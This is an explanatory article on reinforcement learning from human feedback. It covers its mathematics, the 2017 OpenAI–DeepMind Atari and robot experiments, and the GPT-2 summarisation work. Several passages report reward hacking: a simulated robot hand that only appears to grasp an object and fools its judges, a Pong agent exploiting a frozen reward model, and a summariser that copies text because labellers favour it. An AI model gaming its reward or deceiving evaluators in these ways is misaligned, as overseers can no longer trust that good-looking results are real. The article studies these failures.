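# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its origin at OpenAI, its effect on deployed language models, and whether it makes them unpredictable

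## How human comparisons become a training signal, and what "unpredictable" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method for deep neural networks in 2017, at first for video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later applied it to language models and used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

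RLHF is also a popular explanation for why language models are hard to predict. Judging that explanation requires a fairly exact idea of what the method does to a model and what "predict" means here.

### Predicting text and answering people

A language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, so a base model also assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

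A base model is trained to predict the next token, and nothing in that objective refers to a user. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" into a base model, it may produce an answer, because answers often follow questions on the web. It may instead produce two more questions from the same forum, or a complaint that salt made the stain worse. All of these are good predictions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes this as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making a model bigger improves its predictions, but that alone does not make it better at following instructions in this way.

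*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers. A perfect predictor of what people write would assert it about half the time.

The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers, people a company pays to write or compare outputs, write good responses, and the model learns to imitate them. RLHF normally follows. Both belong to post-training, all the training that turns a base model into a usable assistant or agent. RLHF is only the part that uses reinforcement learning (adjusting a model based on scores for its outputs) with a reward learned from human judgments. People often use "RLHF" to mean all of post-training, which makes it easy to blame RLHF for the effects of other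 parts.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Labellers are asked to compare outputs because comparing is often easier than writing examples or giving consistent scores. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot. Neither is correct or incorrect, and many people who could write neither can still say which they like better. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Their labellers picked the best of four outputs. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine outputs, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

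The reward model turns these choices into a number. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single score, r. To connect scores with choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 comes to 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. (The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A.)

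Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability it gives to each choice the labeller made. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of that probability. When the two scores in a pair differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the model ranks the pair as the labeller did and 1.31 if it ranks them the other way, so the adjustments come mostly from pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

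The predicted choice between two replies to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every reply would change no prediction. A reward of 2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of the alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the rewards so that the labellers' own written answers averaged 0.

The choices are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers whose comparisons they had trained on, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers, which is about as accurate as another person would have been. Under the simplifying assumptions that every pair had the same reward gap and that labellers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

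The formula also cannot distinguish doubt from disagreement. If A wins 73% of the time, every labeller may be wavering, or 73% may firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The fitted gap between the scores is 1 in both cases. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat fitting a reward model as an election. They show that with unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the fitted rewards rank replies by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the reply to a randomly drawn rival. This voting rule favours replies that few people object to over replies that some love and others hate, and critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. A company that fits a Bradley–Terry model to its labellers' choices is using something close to this rule, whether or not it intends to.

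The score also combines everything that influenced the labeller's choice, including honesty, tone, format, length and how the interface framed the question. Lambert regards combining so many qualities into one number as a root cause of the biases that RLHF produces. If labellers tend to pick longer answers, it is impossible to tell from a long answer's high score alone whether they liked its length or its content.

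### Training the policy

The reinforcement learning stage changes the language model itself. Researchers call the model the policy, π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible reply y to a prompt x. Its starting point, written ρ here, is usually the model after SFT.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook on the method, Lambert describes one training step. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the reply's original probability, and the software subtracts a penalty from the score if the policy has made the reply more probable. An optimisation algorithm (PPO, in OpenAI's early work) then changes the policy's weights so that replies with above-average final scores become more likely and the others less likely. Training repeats this over many batches of replies.

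The penalty is a cost on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting model:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ), summed over all replies y

In words: take the policy's own replies, ask how many times more probable each has become since the start, and average the logarithms. The result is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The full objective for a prompt is

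J(π) = expected reward − β KL(π‖ρ)

where β sets the price of moving away from ρ. (Conventions differ. Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty.)

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly because their reward model had been trained on text from the starting model, so its scores became less reliable the more the policy differed from that model. In some tasks, they had also asked labellers to judge only style, and they relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

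The KL penalty would be useful even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on whichever reply scores highest. Such a policy would give the same goldfish poem every time it was asked for one.

With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution. The derivation follows Rafailov and colleagues. Because the prompt x is fixed throughout, the notation omits it.

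1. Put both terms under one sum: J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) ].
2. Write r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β). The bracket becomes −β log( π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).
3. The product ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1 over all replies. Call its sum Z and divide by it: π_opt(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. Substitute this into the sum: J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt).

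Z depends on the starting model, the rewards and β, but not on π, so training cannot change the term β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when π equals π_opt, which gives

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Each reply keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and a rescaling makes the total 1 again.

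Take the wine stain, and suppose that the starting model has only three possible replies. The probabilities and rewards are invented.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions from the forum | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| "Blot it with cold water." | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

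At β = 1, the three multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the original probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each product by their sum, 2.15, gives the new probabilities. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and the step-by-step reply has nearly all of the probability.

The compromise in the β = 1 column reaches the optimum, J = 0.77. Leaving the model unchanged gives J = 0.5, and moving all the probability to the best-scoring reply gives −0.30, a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30.

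In this example, two replies from the starting model to the same question differ 54% of the time. At the β = 1 optimum they differ 66% of the time, and at the β = 0.25 optimum only 10%. The same method with the same rewards can therefore make a model's answers more varied or far less varied, depending on the weight of the penalty and on the starting model.

In practice β has often been small. For two summarisation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues set it at 0.1 and 0.03, with rewards scaled to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs. At β = 0.1, one standard deviation of extra reward multiplies a summary's probability, relative to the others, by about 22,000. This is a strong effect, but less drastic than it sounds, because any particular summary of up to 75 tokens is very improbable to begin with, and some are many orders of magnitude less probable than others.

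The formula only reweights replies that the starting model could already give. If ρ gives a reply zero probability, no finite reward can make the trained model use it, because, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) notes, the objective drops to minus infinity for any policy that does. But language models give almost every string of text some probability, however tiny, so this limit rules out very little. At β = 0.1, a reply that the starting model would produce once in a million tries needs a reward lead of only about 1.4 to become as likely as one that it produces nearly every time. Training can therefore bring out a behaviour that the starting model could already produce but that nobody had ever seen.

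Real training only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate way of pursuing the objective. The formulas that such algorithms use at each step are also stand-ins for the objective. Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall in a case where they knew the true reward, because they had replaced the human labellers with an automatic sentiment classifier. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them according to the formula for the optimum. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, the policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the starting model.

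The derivation also assumes that the probabilities for each prompt can change independently of those for other prompts. This idealisation matters a good deal for predictability, because a real network uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that makes cheerful replies more likely in one kind of conversation can therefore make them more likely in others, and the formula doesn't show which ones.

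Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways the procedure can fail: the training target can differ from what people want, or training can fail to reach the target. A strange habit in a finished model might come from either failure, and we can't tell which from the habit alone.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People who call language models unpredictable can mean quite different things, and RLHF is a better suspect for some than for others.

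One sense of "unpredictable" is output variability, where a model gives different answers to the same prompt or a similar one. A chatbot asked to name a kitten might suggest Miso on Monday and Biscuit on Tuesday. Much of this variability comes from drawing tokens at random, which base models do without any human feedback. Ziegler and colleagues print several continuations of the same passage from their starting model and from the model after RLHF, and each model's continuations differ from one another.

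An unforeseen training effect is behaviour produced by training that the designers did not intend or expect. For example, a model might answer a question about the time in Tokyo with four paragraphs on time zones, because labellers liked thorough answers and nobody had thought about quick questions. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) recounts a documented case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images, so it learned to move between them and the object, where they could not tell that it wasn't grasping it. Behaviour like this can be perfectly regular even though nobody expected it.

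"Unpredictable" can also describe unexplained behaviour, where nobody can tell from a model's internals why it acted as it did or what it will do in a new situation. For example, an assistant might polish one cover letter and refuse a nearly identical one the next day, and its makers could inspect every number in the network without finding the reason. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to measure honesty, which meant comparing the model's statements with its beliefs. They called the model "a big black box", concluded that they could not infer its beliefs, and instead measured whether its statements were true. Interpretability research tries to address this kind of unpredictability by explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

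Something can be unpredictable in one of these three senses but not in the others. A fair die varies as much as six outcomes allow, yet its behaviour is well understood. The wine-stain policy at β = 0.25 gives the same reply 95% of the time, but that does not help predict how a real network would answer a question about red ink. So evidence that RLHF narrows a model's answers is evidence against it causing output variability. RLHF may still cause unforeseen training effects, since heavy optimisation of an imperfect score is an obvious way to produce them.

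Some people believe RLHF makes language models unpredictable, while others believe the unpredictability comes from training large neural networks, with or without human feedback.

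## Atari games and simulated robots, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. The networks started from random weights and were trained on no text, so language modelling cannot explain any odd behaviour they showed.

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that assigns a number to what the agent (the program in training) does at each moment. A video game's score can serve as one, but nobody knows how to write a formula that uses a robot's sensor readings to reward it for scrambling an egg. Christiano and colleagues warned that a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted. They hoped that human feedback would reduce such surprises.

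### Ratings and rankings before 2017

By 2017, the idea of learning a reward from people was about a decade old. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a Tetris program by signalling approval or disapproval of its moves. The program fitted a simple linear model to these signals and then chose the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines, but it never improved on that. The strongest self-taught Tetris programs played at random for their first hundred games or more, but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

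Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves (*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, 2009). A move that earns praise in the first game may earn nothing in the third, so a model of the trainer's scores has to change as the trainer's standards do.

Other researchers asked for rankings. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, argued that numerical rewards are often unavailable, or that people make them up to suit the algorithm. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, worked with one robot in a maze and with two interacting robots. They were interested in robot swarms, whose designer knows what the swarm should do but not what reward to give each robot. In their next algorithm, *APRIL* (2012), an expert compares each new demonstration with the best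 one so far. The program fits a weighted sum of behavioural features to the expert's choices, and picks its next demonstration partly by how informative the expert's answer would be. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small problems, getting an underpowered car up a hill and managing a simulated cancer treatment.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short snippets, which are easier to judge, but the "expert" judging them was a program.

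Christiano and colleagues took the basic loop from Akrour's group: fit a reward to someone's preferences, train the agent on it, then collect more preferences. They asked people to compare short clips, a method that closely follows Wilson's. Their contribution was to do this at a larger scale. The earlier continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, and the learned reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. The 2017 robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, and the Atari networks worked from the pixels on the screen. This took about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

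### How the project began

Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. His early, undated essay on Arbital, *Efficient feedback*, already contains most of the design. It proposes training an evaluator to predict people's ratings, using the evaluator to train the main system while both keep learning, and spending human effort on the most informative cases. It also answers Knox and Stone's worry with an argument for comparisons. People's scores need constant readjustment as a system improves, but "this one is better than that one" keeps its meaning.

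Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought human evaluations were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with the idea. Christiano wanted to get a basic version working so that people could start on those problems. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using synthetic feedback, generated by a program instead of a person, to show that a practical amount of feedback was enough. His manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling.

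The project became a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, did the work at OpenAI but had moved to Google Brain, another Google research group, by the time the conference version appeared.

### Learning the reward during training

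The method runs three processes at once. In the first, the policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the software shows a person pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". In the third, the reward model trains on the answers collected so far, so the predicted reward changes while the policy is learning.

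Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what they were looking at, while for longer clips the time they needed grew in proportion to the length. The researchers chose roughly the length at which this proportional growth began. Labellers took three to five seconds per comparison.

A labeller judges a whole clip, but the reward model gives a number to each moment in it. Adding up these numbers gives the clip's total, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two totals into a predicted choice. The authors made one change to the formula. Even when one clip is obviously better, people sometimes press the wrong key, so the authors assumed that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time:

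P(A preferred to B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability)

The prediction then stays between 5% and 95%. Suppose a labeller accidentally picks the worse of two clips whose totals differ by 10. Under the plain formula, the loss would be about 10, and this one mistake would have a large effect on the reward model. With the change, the loss levels off at about 3, and the mistake has almost no effect.

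The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The average of their rescaled outputs served as the reward. The software also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show labellers. It drew ten candidates for every pair shown and kept those on which the networks' predictions disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random gave better results.

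The researchers also took care that the agents learned the goal only from feedback. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and removed the signals that end an episode. Otherwise, a robot could learn that falling matters just from the simulation stopping whenever it fell over.

### Results on known tasks

Most of the tests used tasks with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and later used to measure its performance. The labellers were contractors who followed instructions rather than personal taste. They received a short description of each task, and those working on Atari first played the game for five minutes. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen". These tests therefore show whether comparisons can convey a goal that somebody already has in mind. As a control, the researchers ran the same method with synthetic labels from a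 program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were as efficient as synthetic ones on some tasks and as little as half as efficient on others. Agents trained on a learned reward performed about as well on average as those trained on the true reward, but their training was less stable and their results varied more. The human results come from a single run per task, and an author did the labelling on two tasks, so small differences between tasks don't mean much.

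The seven Atari games were harder, and the results with 5,500 human comparisons were mixed. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent never learned to beat the first level with human feedback. With synthetic labels it eventually played nearly as well as an agent trained on the score, so the algorithm could learn the game and the problem was the human labels. The authors suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch.

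In Enduro, a racing game, the agent trained on human feedback beat the one trained on the real score. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's post about the work (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), calls this result superhuman. The paper itself describes it only as comparable to that of DQN, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learned from the score. The post also lists Breakout and Qbert as games where the method failed to work at all.

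In Enduro, an agent trained on labellers' preferences did better than one trained on the true reward. That reward comes from passing other cars, and an agent that starts by steering at random almost never passes one, so it has nearly nothing to learn from. Labellers preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing, which gave the agent credit for intermediate steps. Researchers call this reward shaping.

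Human labels also clearly beat synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged simulated robot. Labellers had instructions to look first for a robot that was standing upright. The hand-written reward included a bonus for standing upright too, but it was less useful than the labellers' judgments.

Shaping can arise even without human labellers. Robots trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward, though the labels contained no information beyond that reward. This may be because the reward model also gives credit to whatever usually comes just before a reward. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the cause might be more mundane, such as a change in the scale of the rewards. Either way, these gains show that a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one, but they aren't evidence that the labellers knew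 a better goal.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method was meant for tasks with no reward function. The researchers tried three such tasks and did the labelling themselves. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background confused it.

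According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. The formula combined backward rotation with height and two other terms. The robot did flip, but much less elegantly than the one trained on human feedback.

The 900 comparisons, each between two 1.5-second clips, came to 45 minutes of footage. The policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, so the person saw about 1% of what it did. For an Atari game, the share was about half a percent. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 Atari comparisons cost $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. This answered the objection that human feedback costs too much, at least for tasks that a person can judge in a few seconds.

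It also meant that the reward model was making up its own score for more than 99% of what an Atari agent did.

### Exploiting the learned reward

In the main experiments, the researchers collected new comparisons throughout training. To test whether this mattered, they also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, so that the reward model stopped learning while the policy continued to train. Performance was poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it hit the ball back and forth in the same sequence endlessly.

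The problem in these runs was that the comparisons covered only early play. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike any in the comparisons, where the reward model had to extrapolate. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can overestimate the reward in such situations, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards the error. Human mistakes or a preference for long rallies could not have caused the problem, because the runs used synthetic labels, which always agreed with the true reward.

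This is a very clear example of an unforeseen training effect. The agent did the same thing over and over, which is the opposite of output variability. It happened without human feedback, which suggests that the danger comes from optimising a learned score outside the range of its training data, regardless of who supplied the labels.

The 2017 method had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. The policy started with random weights, so there was little reason to keep it close. The method guarded against errors in the reward model by collecting comparisons throughout training, so that when the policy found behaviour the reward model overrated, a labeller would soon see it and choose the other clip.

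That protection depends on the labeller noticing the problem. It failed with the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the case that Casper and colleagues later cited. Labellers preferred the clips with the fake grasp, and the reward model correctly predicted that preference. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the trick. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that labellers could judge depth.

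The fix was easy because the researchers knew what a grasp looks like and could see that this one was fake. If the people in charge couldn't tell a good result from one that only looks good, they wouldn't know that anything needed fixing.

Amodei acknowledged that the results were limited to very simple environments. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), he suggested that the method could eventually help with tasks whose reward is hard to quantify, such as driving, organising events, writing or providing tech support. By mid-2017, Christiano had built a language-model prototype with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

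## GPT-2 and summaries, 2019 to 2020

Christiano and Radford's 2017 prototype used an LSTM, a kind of network common in language work before the transformer, which the GPT models use. Christiano had hoped to finish a full language-model version in the first half of 2018, but it came out in September 2019.

Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to study human feedback. He saw this work as a first step towards debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure while OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the model the team would later fine-tune.

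### How PPO changes a language model

The team trained its policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had introduced PPO at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. A language model trained with PPO picks a token at each step, just as a game-playing policy picks a move.

The policy writes a batch of replies, and the software records the probability of each token as it is written. Each reply's score is its reward minus the KL penalty. Because a score means little on its own, PPO also trains a value network, which forecasts the final score from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage, A, is the actual score minus the forecast. If the forecast was 1.0 and the reply scored 1.5, the advantage is +0.5, and PPO makes the reply's tokens more probable. If the forecast was 2.0, the same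 score gives an advantage of −0.5, and PPO makes them less probable.

The reward model gives only one score for a whole reply, so the value network, which forecasts that score, is also used to estimate how much each word contributed to it. If the forecast jumps right after a token, that token gets full credit for the jump. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, a token's credit for later jumps shrank by 5% with each further token, so a jump 20 tokens later counted for only 36% as much. The value network is itself learned, and errors in its forecasts can lead to the wrong words being credited.

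Writing replies is expensive, so it makes sense to update the policy several times on each batch. The 2019 project made four passes. The trouble is that the replies came from the policy as it was before these updates, and Schulman and colleagues found that reusing them often changed the policy so much that it broke. PPO's solution is to limit how much a token can gain from one batch. Let q be the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of writing. PPO maximises the average over all tokens of

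min( q A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" moves q to the nearest end of the range if it falls outside, and ε is typically 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 10% and an advantage of +0.5. Raising its probability increases the objective only up to 12%, where q is 1.2. With an advantage of −0.5, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 8%. The "min" handles updates that move a probability in the wrong direction. All tokens share the same weights, so a change made for one can push another token with a positive advantage from 10% down to 7%. The formula then uses the unclipped value, which keeps the incentive to raise the probability again.

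Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The version with the limit ε set to 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy.

The KL penalty, not clipping, keeps the language model close to its starting point. Clipping limits the change in each token's probability separately, so a 48-token summary could in principle become 1.2^48, or about 6,300, times more probable in a single batch. The next batch then starts from the new probabilities.

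### Cheerful stories from 5,000 comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In the two easier tasks, the model read an excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four continuations and picked the happiest in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

Five thousand of these choices per task were enough to produce a model that labellers preferred to the original 88% of the time for happiness and 86% of the time for descriptiveness. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. In the happiness task, the tuned model also beat a model trained on the scores of an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time. The classifier had learned from Amazon reviews, and the sentiment it scored as positive evidently differed from what labellers considered happy in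 a story.

In one printed excerpt, three people walk up to the counter in a police station. The original model continues with introductions and a request to speak to an officer. The policeman smiles in all three of the tuned model's continuations, so the plot has become rather predictable, although the wording still varies.

### The summariser that copied

Summarisation was harder. The team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read", Reddit's usual label for a summary). Both datasets include human-written summaries. For each of the main models, labellers made 60,000 choices among four summaries, and they kept judging new summaries as training changed the model.

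Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% of the time on the news articles, but the model had mostly learned to copy. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that accompanied the paper. The researchers judged accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries per dataset.

| Summaries by | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
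|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after RLHF | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-2 after SFT, then RLHF | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| People | 1% | 3% | – | – |

The copying was somewhat selective. The RLHF model began its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may simply have rewarded copying.

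Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied from the start, its copied sentences were true, and training reinforced the copying. This fits the formula for the KL optimum, in which training multiplies the probability of outputs the starting model already produces. It may also help explain why the starting model mattered so much. The same procedure applied to the SFT model, which had learned from human summaries, produced only 6% copied sentences on TL;DR.

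But accuracy alone doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to the human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the RLHF model's summaries, by 55% to 45% on TL;DR and 60% to 40% on news. The second explanation is that labellers chose copied text to save time. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source takes seconds, while judging whether a paraphrase is fair takes much longer.

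There were signs of a problem with the labels. When choosing among four options, two of the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. The training setup made the problem hard to catch because labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the team often noticed a drop in label quality only after a run had finished.

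The copying was an unforeseen effect of training, but it was very consistent. It arose because the reward model had correctly learned what the labellers chose, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

### A reversed sign

A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward in one training run, which continued overnight while Ziegler and colleagues slept. By the time they looked, the model had learned to continue every excerpt, however innocent, with sexually explicit text.

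Reversing the reward would usually produce gibberish. Training normally maximises the reward minus the penalty, r − β log(π/ρ). Reverse the sign of all of it and the policy gains from low-scoring text and also from moving away from ordinary language. But the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well. The description fits a double reversal, in which the penalty changed sign twice and ended up where it started:

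−r − β log(π/ρ)

The best policy for this objective gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ exp(−r/β). Gibberish is very improbable under ρ, so it stays improbable. Among the fluent continuations, those with the lowest scores gain the most. Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, so the reward model had learned to score it very low. With the sign reversed, those low scores became high rewards, and the policy learned to produce that content.

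The researchers suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line. The labellers would have seen the problem hours earlier.

Anyone who knew about the two signs could have predicted the result of this run from the formula and the labelling instructions, even though it looks about as bad as an unforeseen training effect can.

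### Better labels and larger models

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

The team changed how it worked with labellers. It paid them by the hour and had them write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and fired the weakest performers. The team also began alternating between collecting a large batch of labels and training on all the labels so far, rather than collecting labels during training.

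When comparing two summaries, labellers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time. That was about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%), since the difference was within the margin of error.

The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and started from SFT on Reddit summaries. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The larger RLHF model did better still. Part of its advantage came from writing longer summaries, but its preference rate was still about 65% after a correction for length. Its summaries also shared slightly less of their wording with the posts than the SFT model's did.

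It is less clear how much credit RLHF deserves. The labelling took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that a fair test would have spent similar effort on writing excellent summaries for SFT, which they couldn't afford. The SFT models had instead learned from summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The comparison therefore shows that RLHF beat imitation of ordinary summaries, but does not show how it would compare with imitation of very good ones.

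The models also summarised news articles without any further training. On a seven-point scale, the larger RLHF model scored 5.25, close to the 5.4 of an equally large model trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. The equivalent SFT model trained on Reddit scored 4.41. About two thirds of the Reddit posts were about relationships, yet the preferences learned from them carried over to news. This transfer was welcome in this case, although the training objective did not specify it.

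The results on news articles also suggest that laziness doesn't fully explain the labellers' preferences. Even the new, carefully trained labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 of 143 such comparisons, those in which labellers had strongly preferred the opening sentences, and mostly agreed with the labellers. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, probably because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it contained information that wasn't in the article.

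In 2019, labellers chose the first three sentences of a Reddit post over the human summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 simple copying did poorly. This would be expected if the earlier labellers had been taking a shortcut, though labelling wasn't the only change, since the 2020 team also filtered the dataset more strictly. The copying problem thus seems to have come from hasty labelling in the Reddit dataset and, at least partly, from poor reference summaries in the news dataset.

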